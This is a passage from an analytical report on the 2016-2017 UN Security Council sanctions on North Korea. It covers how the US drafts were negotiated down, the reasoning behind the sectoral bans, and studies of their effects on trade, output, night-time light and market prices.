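The oil rules brought back the earlier livelihood wording, requiring that refined fuel sold under the limit be exclusively for livelihood purposes. In practice, this left each supplier to judge its own sales, as China had judged its own coal imports. The Council was stricter about crude above the limit. The Committee had to approve each shipment in advance, so any member could block one.

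### Machinery, vehicles and metals

Until December 2017 the Council's limits on North Korea's imports had mostly covered weapons technology, luxury goods and, more recently, fuel. Resolution 2397 banned sales to North Korea of industrial machinery, transport vehicles, and iron, steel and other metals. The US Mission valued these goods at nearly $1.2 billion a year, about 30% of the country's imports in 2016.

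This ban went well beyond the earlier lists of equipment with possible military uses. The two customs chapters for machinery include water pumps and refrigerators as well as machine tools, and the chapters for metals include nails and hand tools. The ban applied whether or not a seller suspected a link to the weapons program. The Committee could exempt goods for aid work case by case, but the ban had no general livelihood exemption like the earlier one for coal.

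The ban itself contained only one exception, for spare parts needed to keep North Korea's civilian airliners safe. The resolution lists eight aircraft types, all of Soviet, Russian or Ukrainian design. Safronkov specifically mentioned this exception after the vote.

### What China and Russia removed in September

The first US version of resolution 2375 would have gone much further. The *Draft DPRK Resolution* (2017) is dated 6 September, five days before the vote, and Human Rights Voices, a monitoring website, published a comparison with the final text. The main differences were these:

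| Subject | US draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | Total ban | Freeze at each supplier's previous level |
| Refined petroleum | Total ban | 2 million barrels a year |
| Textiles | Immediate ban | Ban, with 90 days for existing contracts |
| Overseas workers | No new permits, and expulsion of those sending money to the government | No new permits |
| Joint ventures | Closure within 90 days | Closure within 120 days, with more exceptions |
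| Russian coal through Rajin | End of the exemption | Exemption kept |
| Asset freeze | Kim Jong Un, the ruling party and the whole government | One military official and three party bodies |
| Listed ships on the high seas | Inspection by force if necessary | Inspection only with the flag state's consent |

The asset freeze could have been almost as broad as the oil ban. The North Korean government owns or controls most of the country's companies that trade abroad, so freezing all its foreign assets and forbidding anyone to pay it would have made most remaining trade illegal. The US draft made exceptions only for diplomatic missions and for purposes such as humanitarian aid that the Committee approved in advance.

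The proposal to inspect ships by force would also have changed the resolution's legal basis. The draft invoked Chapter VII of the UN Charter without limiting itself to Article 41, which covers measures short of force. It authorised states to use "all necessary measures" against the ships, the Council's usual wording for permitting force. The adopted text restored the reference to Article 41. Three months later, resolution 2397 required states to seize ships in their ports if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and allowed them to seize ships under their jurisdiction in their territorial waters. It still did not authorise boarding by force on the high seas.

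Washington gave up the oil embargo to avoid a major rift with China and Russia, according to ECFR's *Trump Administration Pulls Back from Aggressive U.N. Resolution on North Korea*. Chinese officials had said privately that an embargo could cause massive instability in North Korea, and both countries raised humanitarian concerns. American and Chinese diplomats held the final negotiations on the Sunday night before the vote, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

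It is harder to say which country removed which measures. Russia's foreign ministry claimed that it had worked with China to revise a "super-hard" draft that risked a humanitarian disaster, according to NK News' *Moscow, Beijing “revised” tough sanctions proposed by U.S* (2017), but Russia had an obvious reason to take credit. The exemption for Rajin clearly reflects Russian interests and the one for hydroelectric projects reflects Chinese interests, but the published texts do not show who objected to the other measures. American diplomats may also have included some demands mainly to trade them away, since they can hardly have expected China to approve a freeze on all of North Korea's foreign assets.

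China and Russia did not get everything they wanted. The Council added new language about sovereignty, reducing tensions and a peaceful settlement, but Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, complained that the sponsors had been reluctant to reaffirm the "four nos". These were American assurances that the United States would not seek regime change, regime collapse, accelerated reunification or a military advance into the North. Although Nebenzia had told the Council in August that sanctions pressure was exhausted and that it must not use sanctions for "economic asphyxiation", he voted for the September resolution.

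Some of the measures China and Russia blocked in September came back in December. The order to send workers home was broader than the expulsion clause in the original draft, which had covered only workers sending money to the government. The Council also froze the assets of the armed forces ministry, a measure that had been in the first September draft but not in the adopted text. The refined petroleum limit, at 11% of 2016 imports, came close to the total ban that Washington had first requested. The crude ban and the freeze on Kim's assets did not return. China and Russia had therefore only delayed some of the American demands, but they kept blocking the ones that most threatened the regime's survival.

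After the September vote, Rathbone and Jeydel saw few options left for the Council. They listed a complete oil ban, the return of all overseas workers and the closure of North Korean embassies, and warned that the regime "would be unable to sustain itself" under any one of them. Three months later the Council ordered the workers home. The regime survived, but the deadline was long and compliance was incomplete, so this did not fully test the prediction.

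### The promise in paragraph 28

In resolution 2375 the Council had expressed its "determination to take further significant measures" if North Korea conducted another nuclear test or missile launch. Paragraph 28 of resolution 2397 repeated this and added a more specific commitment. If North Korea tested another nuclear device, launched a missile of intercontinental range, or conducted a launch that contributed to developing such missiles, the Council "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum". This commitment did not cover ordinary short-range tests.

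The US Mission called this a commitment, and the Council did use the word "decides", which normally introduces a binding obligation. But paragraph 28 did not specify the size or timing of the next cut, or distinguish crude oil from refined fuel. Most importantly, the cut would need a new resolution, which any permanent member could still veto, because a Council resolution cannot remove a veto that the UN Charter grants.

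The Council could have made the next cut automatic by writing into resolution 2397 a lower limit that would take effect after another launch. In 2015 it had arranged for old sanctions on Iran to return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless it voted to keep them lifted. A veto of that vote would have brought the sanctions back, whereas under paragraph 28 a veto helped the side that opposed sanctions.

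The promise would also have been hard for China to keep. Refined fuel made up 500,000 of the 4.5 million barrels that North Korea could still import, so even a complete ban on it would have reduced the legal total by only 11%. Any larger reduction would have required cutting crude, which China mostly supplied and had protected in both September and December.

North Korea launched more intercontinental missiles in 2022, and the United States proposed a resolution that included lower oil limits. On 26 May, 13 members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it, according to Security Council Report.

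## Why the Council moved from weapons goods to the wider economy

The Council passed five broad resolutions in under 22 months, each in response to a weapons test. It never voted on a plan to shut down North Korea's foreign trade.

| Resolution | Test that prompted it | Adopted | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2270 | Fourth nuclear test, 6 January 2016 | 2 March 2016 | 56 |
| 2321 | Fifth nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | 30 November 2016 | 82 |
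| 2371 | Second intercontinental missile launch, 28 July 2017 | 5 August 2017 | 8 |
| 2375 | Sixth nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | 11 September 2017 | 8 |
| 2397 | Third intercontinental missile launch, 28 November 2017 | 22 December 2017 | 24 |

The date of the last launch comes from the United Nations' *8151st Security Council Meeting* (2017) and is in New York time. It was already 29 November in Korea.

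The August figure understates how long the Council took. 38 North's *Delaying Tactics* (2017) treats resolution 2371 as a response to both intercontinental missile launches in July 2017. The first was on 4 July, 32 days before the vote. If the count starts from that launch, the Council's average response time was 21 days in 2017, compared with 69 in 2016, so it still acted about three times as fast.

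The Council probably acted faster in 2017 than in 2016 partly because diplomats had fewer new rules to write. In late 2016 they had to agree on a coal ceiling and a way to count purchases against it, while in August 2017 they mostly removed exemptions they had written the year before. The December resolution contained more new rules and took longer. September fits this explanation less well, because the Council agreed on a textile ban and its first limits on ordinary fuel in eight days. But it was working to a deadline, since Nikki Haley had told the Council the day after the nuclear test that she wanted a vote the following Monday. The missiles tested that summer could probably reach the American mainland, which gave Washington a reason to hurry that it had not had in 2016.

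American bargaining tactics also saved time, because each time North Korea tested again, Washington already had a list of measures it had failed to get the time before. Richard Nephew, who had worked on UN sanctions against Iran at the US State Department, writes in *Evaluating the Trump Administration's Approach to Sanctions* (2019) that US diplomats accepted partial measures and used the next test to argue for widening them. Members of other Council delegations told him the Americans were very effective in 2017. His example is the limit on refined fuel, which the Council set in September and cut by three-quarters in December.

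### The revenue argument

Ten years of blocking parts had not stopped the weapons program, so the Council began to restrict what North Korea could earn as well as what it could buy. When the Council adopted its first mineral bans in March 2016, Samantha Power put North Korea's income from coal at about $1 billion a year. The case for restricting coal, which was not a weapons good, was that money is fungible, so income from coal could pay for weapons.

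The Council applied this reasoning more broadly with each round. In March 2016 it still allowed coal sales that served livelihoods and did not raise money for weapons. In August 2017 it expressed concern that North Korea used the wages of its citizens working abroad to support its nuclear and missile programs. *Testing the Protective Reach of UN Sanctions for North Korean Migrant Workers*, by the international lawyer Larissa van den Herik, quotes that paragraph. By December, in the preamble of resolution 2397, the Council recognised that trade in whole sectors contributed to those programs. It no longer mattered whether a particular coal shipment was harmless, because the Council now objected to the income of the whole sector.

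The premise that trade income supported North Korea's weapons programs is sound. The government controlled most of the companies that traded abroad, and John Park had described how the regime spent some of its coal money on weapons-related purchases. But whether losing income reduces weapons spending depends on how the government divides what is left.

Suppose that exports bring in $3 billion a year and the weapons programs need $300 million of that. The $300 million is invented, since nobody outside North Korea knows the real figure. The table below compares a government that pays for weapons first with one that cuts all spending evenly. It uses the approximate share of exports banned after each 2017 resolution, with coal counted at its 2016 value.

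| Exports banned by | Share banned | Income left | Weapons money if paid first | Weapons money if cut evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 62% | $1.14 billion | $300 million | $114 million |
| September 2017 | 89% | $330 million | $300 million | $33 million |
| December 2017 | 97% | $90 million | $90 million | $9 million |

If the government pays for weapons first, the August and September bans take no money from the weapons program, while the money for everything else falls from $2.7 billion to $30 million. Because money is fungible, the government can spend coal revenue on missiles, but it can also undercut the sanctions by spending money meant for food on missiles when the coal revenue stops.

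North Korea was probably closer to the weapons-first case. Nephew suggested in *Sanctions in Search of a Strategy* (38 North, June 2017) that the country's leaders might keep their weapons whatever the consequences, because they saw them as their only guarantee of survival. But Kim Jong Un also had to keep soldiers and officials loyal, so some of the loss could have reached the program earlier than the table shows. The table also leaves out savings, smuggling and theft by hackers, all of which would have reduced the loss.

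The revenue argument sets no clear limit on what to ban. It applies even to foreign tourism, which brings in hard currency, and to donated grain, which saves the government from having to buy grain. The Council banned neither, and it let crude oil continue to flow. There were humanitarian reasons to allow food aid and political reasons to allow Chinese oil.

The argument also doesn't explain the import bans. If North Korea cannot buy machinery or diesel, it keeps the money it would have spent on them. These bans make sense if the army would have used the goods, or if economic hardship might force the government to change its policy. The army needs diesel and trucks. But the December ban also covered refrigerators and nails, which is easier to explain as coercion than as an attempt to keep equipment from the army.

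Park's point that legal trade gave cover to weapons purchases is a stronger reason for some of the export bans. Closing a company that sells coal removes that cover even if the government protects its weapons budget. This reasoning applies better to the state trading companies that sold minerals than to a factory sewing coats for a Chinese brand.

### Why China and Russia agreed

China and Russia could each have vetoed any of the five resolutions. Outsiders have to infer why they did not, mostly from the timing and from what the two countries got in return.

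The tests made a veto difficult. Both governments had voted for every round of UN sanctions since 2006, and vetoing new ones after a larger nuclear test would have meant abandoning a position they had held for a decade. North Korea also showed little concern for Chinese interests. It carried out its sixth nuclear test, which people felt in northeastern China, while Xi Jinping was hosting the BRICS summit in Xiamen.

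The United States was also pressuring Chinese companies. In September 2016 it charged Dandong Hongxiang, a trading company near the North Korean border, with helping a sanctioned North Korean bank. In June 2017 it moved to cut the Bank of Dandong off from the US financial system. Chinese banks had already seen how such measures affected other banks. *Targeting Bad Apples or the Whole Barrel?*, a chapter from a research project led by the sociologist Grégoire Mallard, describes how US authorities fined global banks billions of dollars between 2005 and 2015 for dollar transactions involving Iran and Sudan that US law banned but UN resolutions did not. Many banks then stopped doing business with Iran altogether, because checking each payment cost more than the business was worth.

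There is no clear evidence that this pressure changed China's votes. The timing is consistent with an effect, but the United States used the threat sparingly. Nephew wrote in his 2019 assessment that Washington had never put as much effort into sanctions on North Korea as it had into those on Iran from 2006 to 2013. He thought that doing so could endanger a trade deal with China.

The pressure may still have made a UN resolution look like the better option for Beijing. When China and Russia opposed broad Council sanctions on Iran, the United States and the European Union imposed their own. The Americans and Europeans had almost no trade with North Korea to cut off, so imposing their own sanctions there would have meant punishing Chinese companies. By agreeing to UN sanctions, China could at least help write the rules.

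This may also explain why, as van den Herik points out, the heaviest sanctions on North Korea came from the Security Council, while the heaviest on Iran came from the United States and the European Union. About nine-tenths of North Korea's trade went through China, so broad sanctions could not work without Chinese cooperation.

China and Russia also obtained exceptions for the trade they cared about most. China kept its crude oil sales and its hydroelectric projects on the border, while Russia kept its coal route through Rajin and got two years to send workers home. China had already taken on part of the cost of the August resolution when it suspended coal imports in February, and Nephew thought this had probably made its vote easier. The US Mission estimated that the resolution would cost North Korea more than $1 billion a year, but Nephew wrote in 38 North that the figure falls below $700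 million without coal.

Voting for a resolution was also easier than enforcing it. By 3 August 2017, only 95 of the UN's 193 members had reported on how they were carrying out resolution 2270, and 77 had reported on resolution 2321. Two days later, the Council put off some of its disagreements by telling the 1718 Committee to identify more banned goods and ships by a deadline. If the Committee failed, the Council would take up the matter itself. Nephew thought this was a face-saving way to postpone the argument, because the same 15 governments sit on both bodies.

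When the Panel of Experts found violations, it usually blamed particular companies or agencies and let their government respond before publication. *Targeting Bad Apples or the Whole Barrel?* gives the example of Russian companies that formed banned joint ventures with North Korean state firms. The Panel could secure Moscow's support for its investigation by letting the Russian government claim that the companies had acted against its wishes. This practice made it easier for governments to accept sanctions that their own companies might violate.

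### Whether the sanctions were still targeted

Van den Herik calls the widening of the North Korea sanctions "re-comprehensivisation". She argues that by the end of 2017 the Council had returned, at least on paper, to the kind of comprehensive sanctions it had given up after Iraq. She sees a similar trend in the sanctions on Iran, but not in other UN sanctions regimes, which remained narrow. She stresses that widespread evasion made the sanctions on North Korea much weaker in practice.

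Part of the dispute is about terminology. *Targeting Bad Apples or the Whole Barrel?* counts sectoral restrictions as targeted tools, along with asset freezes and travel bans. But an asset freeze applies to someone the Council has named, usually for a stated reason, while the textile ban covered even garment factories that had nothing to do with weapons. The UN Security Council (2016) described some of its measures as "sectoral bans", which is the more accurate term.

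The chapter also argues that sanctions can become comprehensive without a formal embargo if the list of targets keeps growing. It gives the Panel of Experts an important role in this, because the Panel's job was to find gaps in the sanctions and suggest how to close them. Resolution 2321, for example, told states to limit each North Korean embassy, and each accredited diplomat, to one bank account. In 2017 the Panel recommended preventing diplomats from opening more accounts in relatives' names. In 2018 it suggested extending the limit to all embassy staff, and in 2019 it suggested giving banks the names of diplomats' relatives and letting only one bank in each country hold these accounts. The Council had not required these further measures, but banks used the Panel's reports as a guide to what the resolutions meant.

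The chapter's most dramatic case is SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The Panel reported in 2017 that SWIFT was still serving North Korean banks under UN sanctions. SWIFT cut off the country's last banks that year, including banks the Council had not listed. The chapter suggests that the Panel's criticism contributed, but also that SWIFT may have acted because North Korean hackers had used its messages to steal money from other banks. Since SWIFT had its own reason to cut off North Korea, the case is weak evidence for the Panel's influence.

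This account explains banking better than trade. The Council banned coal in a single vote rather than listing coal companies one at a time, and the chapter acknowledges that in North Korea's case the Council itself widened the sanctions. States did not fully enforce the written rules on trade in goods, whereas banks that feared penalties went further than the banking rules required and refused even legal business.

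By the end of 2017, sanctions banned about 97% of North Korea's exports, but it could still legally buy food, medicine, cloth and many consumer goods. The December ban on machinery, vehicles and metals covered about 30% of its imports. A country normally pays for imports with export earnings, so North Korea would have had to pay for legal imports from savings, credit or illegal income. Iraq had faced a similar problem under its embargo in the early 1990s.

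The Council did not accept that comparison. In resolution 2321 it stressed that the measures were not intended to harm civilians, according to the United Nations, and its exemptions for aid support that claim. But even without intending harm, the Council could foresee that a ban on textiles would put garment workers out of work. Hazel Smith, a specialist on North Korea, later made an ethical case against the sanctions, based partly on such harm.

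A UN commission of inquiry into human rights in North Korea said in its February 2014 report that it did not support sanctions aimed at the population or the economy as a whole. In 2017, according to van den Herik, the UN's special rapporteur on the country warned that sanctions could harm sectors that ordinary people depended on.

Governments still had good reason to call the sanctions targeted. *Targeting Bad Apples or the Whole Barrel?* argues that openly comprehensive sanctions had lacked legitimacy since Iraq, and that China and Russia would not have accepted them. The chapter calls the idea of targeting a useful fiction. But the sanctions did stop short of being comprehensive, because China and Russia removed measures from the drafts, including a total oil ban and a freeze on all of the North Korean government's assets.

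### Pressure without an agreed end

Nephew's main criticism in 2017 was that Washington kept increasing the pressure without deciding what result it would accept. In June he asked in 38 North whether North Korea would give up its weapons under any circumstances, and he saw little in history to suggest it would. Sweden and Libya had abandoned plans for nuclear weapons, but neither had built one. South Africa had given up real weapons, but it did so as apartheid was ending. Sanctions had failed to change the policies of India and Pakistan. These cases are few and mixed, but none offers much support for using sanctions to disarm a country like North Korea.

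His criticism became sharper after the August resolution. He feared that American officials would mistake a unanimous vote for progress and put off the harder decision about negotiations. He wrote in 38 North that sanctions had become a "surrogate for strategy" and that the United States should seek a deal to reduce the threat from weapons North Korea already had. He saw little encouragement from North Korea, but pointed out that Iran had also called its nuclear enrichment non-negotiable before talks began.

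Supporters of sanctions replied that North Korea would not negotiate seriously until it faced much more pressure. The former US officials David Cohen and Anthony Ruggiero argued that nobody had yet properly tried such pressure, and Nephew agreed that less effort had gone into sanctions on North Korea than into those on Iran. Ruggiero also feared that the August resolution would make the Trump administration less willing to use the full economic power of the United States.

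Supporters' best example was Iran, where seven years of growing UN and US sanctions preceded the 2015 nuclear deal. Nephew accepted that the sanctions had helped. But Iran had also received offers that set out what it could gain, including a 2008 proposal to treat it eventually like any other state without nuclear weapons. Iran also had no bomb to give up, whereas North Korea already had nuclear weapons and, by August 2017, missiles that could probably reach the United States. Another seven years of gradual pressure would have given North Korea time to build many more.

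Nephew was less critical in 2019, when he praised the Trump administration for working through the UN and for being "admirably clear" that its goal was complete disarmament. In the same essay he complained about the lack of a coherent objective, which seems contradictory. He probably meant that the goal was clear but took no account of why North Korea wanted the weapons. He also wrote that Washington had never properly explained what sanctions relief North Korea could earn through smaller steps, and that there were few new sanctions left to try.

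The UN resolutions had the same gap. In Resolution 2397, the Council promised further petroleum cuts, but on relief it said only that it was prepared to "suspend or lift" measures depending on North Korea's compliance. It did not say what North Korea would receive for stopping tests or closing a reactor. Its basic demand, unchanged since 2006, was that North Korea give up all its nuclear weapons and programs completely, verifiably and irreversibly. Lifting any of the sanctions would also require a new resolution, which the United States could veto.

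## Effects on trade, output and prices from 2017

North Korea's recorded exports fell by about 90% between 2016 and 2018. South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, publishes trade figures from KOTRA, the trade promotion agency, alongside its own estimates of North Korean growth. The table below uses the bank's *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2018* (2019) and the editions for 2019 (2020) and 2020 (2021). The trade values for 2016 are calculated from the growth rates for 2017.

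| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports, $ billion | 2.82 | 1.77 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Imports, $ billion | 3.71 | 3.78 | 2.60 | 2.97 | 0.77 |
| Trade deficit, $ billion | 0.89 | 2.01 | 2.36 | 2.69 | 0.68 |
| GDP growth | 3.9% | −3.5% | −4.1% | 0.4% | −4.5% |

North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 to keep out COVID-19, so 2018 and 2019 are the only full years that show the effects of the sanctions without those of the closure.

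The fall in exports is about what full compliance would have produced. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions*, put the banned share of North Korea's earlier exports at 88%. Textile exports fell by 99.5% in 2018 and mineral exports by 92.4%. The small rise in exports in 2019 came from watches, footwear, hats and wigs, which the Council had not banned. But these figures cover only recorded exports, and a customs service that let banned coal through would have had good reason not to report it.

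Imports held up much better than exports. They fell by $1.18 billion in 2018, almost exactly the US Mission's $1.2 billion valuation of the newly banned machinery, vehicles and metals. Imports of textile materials were still legal but also fell, by a third, probably because garment factories no longer needed foreign cloth for export orders. Total imports rose again in 2019. North Korea was still buying a lot of what it could legally buy, although it had very little left to sell.

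North Korea's trade deficits for 2017 to 2019 add up to about $7 billion, and how it paid for them is unclear. The United States estimated that overseas workers earned the state about $500 million a year, which is less than a fifth of the 2019 deficit. The rest must have come from savings, credit, aid or income that no customs service recorded, such as smuggled coal or stolen money. The mix matters a lot because smuggling could continue to fund deficits after savings ran out.

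### The Bank of Korea's growth estimates

The Bank estimates that the economy shrank by 7.5% over 2017 and 2018 together. The fall in 2018 was the largest since 1997, during the famine. From 2016 to 2019, mining output fell by 27% and heavy industry by 23%, while services grew by about 2%. Mining and manufacturing account for nearly all of the decline in GDP, as one would expect if sanctions were the main cause.

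These estimates warrant a lot of caution. *Studying Economic Black Holes* (Haggard, Kim and Lee, 2025) reports that the Bank starts from physical quantities, such as tons of steel and kilograms of rice, and supplements them with information from South Korea's intelligence service. It then values the quantities using South Korean prices and value-added ratios, which assumes that a North Korean steel mill adds the same share of value to its output as a South Korean one. The Bank publishes the results but not the quantities, so outsiders can't check the estimates.

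The method also misses much of the private trade in North Korea's markets. Haggard and colleagues describe an alternative series based on night-time light, which rises after 2000 while the Bank's series stays flat. The gap widened as the informal economy grew. If the Bank missed the growth of the markets, it could also have missed a slump in them after 2017.

The Bank estimates that light industry, which includes clothing, shrank by only 1.5% between 2016 and 2019, although North Korea lost nearly all of its textile exports. That decline is surprisingly small, even though light industry also includes food and tobacco, and some factories may have switched to making clothes for North Koreans.

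The return to growth in 2019 is even less certain. The Bank attributed it to higher foreign trade and the absence of new UN sanctions since 2017, according to Asia Business Daily's *Despite Sanctions, North Korea's Growth Rate Turns Positive After 3 Years* (2020). But imports made up about nine-tenths of the increase in trade, so the trade deficit also grew. William Brown complained in 38 North's *South Korea's Central Bank Report Exaggerates North Korea's Economic Growth* (2020) that the Bank added exports and imports into a "virtually meaningless" total and did not explain the record deficit. Growth of 0.4% is also far too small for the Bank's method to distinguish from zero.

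### Measuring how exposed each county was

National figures make it hard to separate the effect of sanctions from that of a bad harvest or a policy change in the same year. Kim and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing 174 counties. If counties that made banned goods did worse than counties that did not, sanctions are a more likely explanation.

North Korea publishes no county output figures, so Kim and colleagues inferred what each county made from newspaper reports. A South Korean research institute had recorded the location and industry of all 2,960 companies mentioned in two state newspapers from 2000 to 2019. Kim and colleagues used the manufacturers and power plants that had appeared by 2015. They treated the number of mentions as a rough guide to a company's size, on the assumption that the newspapers write more about important factories.

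A county's exposure to export sanctions is based on the share of each industry's 2011 to 2015 exports that the UN later banned. This share was 0.997 for clothing and zero for furniture. The county's exposure is the average of these shares across its companies, with each company weighted by log(1 + mentions) so that a few frequently mentioned factories do not dominate.

Take an invented county with a garment factory that the papers mentioned seven times and a furniture workshop that they mentioned once. The weights are log 8 and log 2, or three to one, so the county's exposure is:

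(0.75 × 0.997) + (0.25 × 0) = 0.75

The average county scored 0.55. A quarter of counties were below 0.39 and a quarter above 0.73.

A second measure estimates how much factories depended on banned imports. It uses a Chinese table from 2002 showing how much each industry buys from every other, because no such table exists for North Korea. Car makers scored 0.70 and clothing makers 0.02.

The export measure leaves out mining, so it does not cover coal, the country's biggest export. It also does not account for how much of its output an industry exported, only how much of those exports the UN banned. Haggard and colleagues report that Yangdok, a county with furniture, lumber and food companies, suffered least. But the UN banned 96% of wood exports and 94% of food exports, so by this measure lumber and food were among the most exposed industries. Yangdok's companies probably sold mostly to other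 North Koreans. The hardest-hit county, Pihyon, made clothing and petrochemicals.

### Light as a substitute for output figures

Kim and colleagues measured the change in each county's night-time light between 2013 and 2019. The satellite they used passes over North Korea at about 1:30 a.m., when shops have closed and nobody is farming. Defectors told them that some factories ran around the clock and that cities other than Pyongyang turned off their street lights before midnight. Counties with more manufacturing were also brighter in 2015, after allowing for population. Light at that hour is therefore a reasonable proxy for factories and power plants, but a poor one for farms and markets.

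One study found that a county with 10 percentage points more exposure to export sanctions lost about 2.9% more of its night-time light. Exposed and unexposed counties had followed similar paths from 2013 to 2015, so this was not simply an old trend continuing. Exposed counties grew brighter relative to the others in 2016, perhaps because exporters rushed to sell before further bans.

To convert light into output, Kim and colleagues looked at Chinese counties with similar brightness and population density. There, a 1% change in light went with a 0.419% change in GDP. The gap in exposure between a county at the 25th percentile and one at the 75th was 34 percentage points, which gives the difference in lost manufacturing output:

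34 × 0.288 × 0.419 = 4.1%

The 4.1% figure is uncertain because it depends on the conversion rate, which Gibson, Kim and Li (2024) show varies with the size of the area, the period and the satellite. An earlier study of North Korea used a rate of 0.3, which would reduce the figure to 2.9%.

When Kim and colleagues controlled for each county's earlier brightness and other characteristics, the effect of export sanctions was still statistically significant but only about a third as large. They describe the result as robust, which is fair for its direction but less so for its size.

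The evidence on banned imports is weaker. The estimated effect is large and significant when measured from 2014, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero when measured from 2013. Counties that relied on these imports had been growing brighter before the sanctions, possibly because the government was investing in heavy industry, and their later decline could partly reflect the end of that investment.

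### Market prices

Kim and colleagues bought price data from a South Korean company with contacts in markets in six North Korean cities. At least two people in each market recorded prices every week. The data cover about 70 products from 2013 to 2019. The UN banned the export of 20 of these products and the import of eight.

Prices of import-banned products rose by about 38% relative to other products. Their average price doubled between the last quarter of 2017 and the first quarter of 2018, just after resolution 2397. Prices of export-banned products hardly changed in the two years after each ban. The average price of unsanctioned goods stayed roughly flat for all seven years.

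The increase does not seem to have reached Pyongyang, which would be consistent with the government protecting its elite. But the difference between Pyongyang and the other cities is not statistically significant, since the comparison covers only eight products and Pyongyang is a single city.

Rice prices and the market exchange rate also stayed fairly stable at first. This is surprising because North Korea had just lost most of its export income, and a shortage of dollars should weaken the won and make imports more expensive.

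The won probably held its value partly because the import bans reduced the need for dollars while the export bans reduced the supply. Between 2016 and 2018, exports fell by $2.6 billion and imports by $1.1 billion. North Korea covered the difference by running a larger deficit, so the shortage did not immediately reach the market traders who imported ordinary goods. State companies had earned much of the lost money and may have absorbed the first losses themselves. The won would also have held its value better if the government did not print money to replace its lost revenue. Nobody outside North Korea can say how much each factor contributed.

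The Council had never banned food imports, which helped keep the price of rice stable. Demand for rice may also have fallen, because miners and garment workers who lost their wages had less to spend. A stable rice price is therefore not good evidence that people were eating as well as before.

### From counties to the whole economy

Comparing counties shows which ones did worse, but not how much the country lost. If every county lost 5% because the hardest-hit ones stopped buying from the rest, the comparison would not detect that loss. Adding up the county effects gives a 6.9% fall in output from export sanctions alone, but this estimate does not account for trade between counties.

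Kim and colleagues therefore built a model in which counties trade with each other and with foreign countries. Workers cannot change county, because North Korea restricts internal migration, and after the sanctions they cannot change industry either. An export ban removes a share of foreign demand equal to the share of exports banned. An import ban removes some foreign products and makes the rest a less satisfactory substitute, which raises the effective price of imports:

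price after ÷ price before = (1 − share banned)^(1/(1 − θ))

Here θ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign product with another. Kim and colleagues estimated it at 6, so banning half of an industry's imports raises the effective price by 15%, and banning 95% raises it by 82%. They chose this and two other values so that the model reproduced the observed changes in light and prices and an export-to-GDP ratio of 25%. One of the other values implies that North Korean and foreign goods are poor substitutes for each other, which makes losing trade more damaging.

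The table gives the estimated losses. "Real income" means workers' income from manufacturing, adjusted for prices, not the income of the whole population.

| Scenario | Manufacturing output | Real income |
|---|---|---|
| Export bans only, 2018 deficit | −6.4% | −7.7% |
| Export and import bans, 2018 deficit | −12.9% | −15.3% |
| Same bans, deficit at its pre-sanctions level | −18.6% | −21.5% |
| Same bans, no deficit | −22.0% | −24.4% |
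| No foreign trade at all | −43.7% | −55.9% |

The second row is the main result. The two rows below it show how much the trade deficit cushioned the loss, since a country that can import without exporting still gets materials for its factories. The estimates assume that the recorded deficits are accurate. If North Korea was paying for imports with smuggled exports, the true deficit was smaller and the sanctions did more damage than the main result suggests.

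The government could also have limited the fall in output by subsidising factories that used banned imports. In that version of the model, output falls by only 9.6%, but real income falls by 16.5% because households pay for the subsidies through taxes.

The Bank of Korea's figures imply that manufacturing fell 16.3% from 2017 to 2019, which is close to Kim and colleagues' estimate of 12.9%. But the estimates are not completely independent, because Kim and colleagues used the Bank's GDP figures to set the ratio of exports to GDP.

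The model was much worse at predicting which counties would suffer. When it predicted that one county would lose 10 percentage points more output than another, the actual difference was about 2 points on average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be wrong in some respects, and errors in the newspaper data would also weaken the match between predicted and actual losses. Sanctions probably cut manufacturing output substantially, perhaps by a tenth or more, but the model is not accurate enough to justify the decimal places in 12.9% and 15.3%.

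### Which places lost most

Other studies of night-time light compared types of places rather than exposure to particular bans. *International Isolation and Regional Inequality*, by the economist Yong Suk Lee (2016), covers 1992 to 2013, before the broad UN sanctions. Lee's index rose when governments tightened sanctions on trade, finance, aid or travel, and fell when they relaxed them. Each additional sanction widened the gap in light between Pyongyang and the rest of the country by 1.9%, or about 0.6% in terms of GDP. Manufacturing cities also gained 1% relative to the rest. The largest gain, more than 10%, was in Sinuiju, a trading city on the Chinese border, while traditional ports became relatively darker.

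Lee suggests that the government favoured Pyongyang, that trade moved towards China because China was not enforcing the sanctions, and that domestic manufacturing replaced some imports. He did not find that isolation made industry more advanced. North Korea exported fewer capital-intensive goods and imported more of them.

Park (2022), in *Efficacy of Economic Sanctions against North Korea*, also found that sanctions widened Pyongyang's lead in brightness, but by only about 0.4% for each additional sanction. Manufacturing cities, mining areas and the Chinese border region also became relatively brighter.

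*Are Economic Sanctions against North Korea Effective?* (Son and Cho, 2021) reached a different conclusion about mining. Son and Cho studied 25 major cities and found that growth in night-time light slowed after 2016, most of all in coal-mining cities and in inland cities without much industry. It slowed only slightly in Pyongyang and the cities near China. They also found that some cities grew darker in 2019.

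The disagreement about mining probably comes mostly from timing and method. Lee's period includes the coal boom, and the gain he found in mining areas disappeared once he accounted for world coal prices. Park's study includes years when coal was still legal to export. Counting sanctions also gives a resolution that lists a few people the same weight as one that bans coal. Son and Cho's comparison of cities before and after 2016 is better suited to measuring the effect of the sectoral bans, and a larger slowdown in coal cities is what a coal ban should cause.

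All three studies found that Pyongyang and the Chinese border fared better than much of the interior. A study by Kim Daul also found that nighttime light fell by about 5.4% a year after UN sanctions and that most areas without active trade were directly affected, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dark North Korea "5.4% Decrease in Nighttime Illumination After UN Sanctions"*. The evidence that sanctions spared the capital is fairly good, but the evidence that the government arranged this is weaker, since Pyongyang also had less to lose from a coal ban than a mining town did.

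### What the closure of Kaesong revealed about the satellites

Lee used data from an older satellite program, the US Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), which has serious problems in dark places. *Measurement errors in popular night lights data may bias estimated impacts* (Kim, Gibson and Boe-Gibson, 2024) shows this at the Kaesong industrial complex. More than 54,000 North Koreans lost their jobs when the complex closed in 2016, so any useful measure of economic activity should show a sharp fall there.

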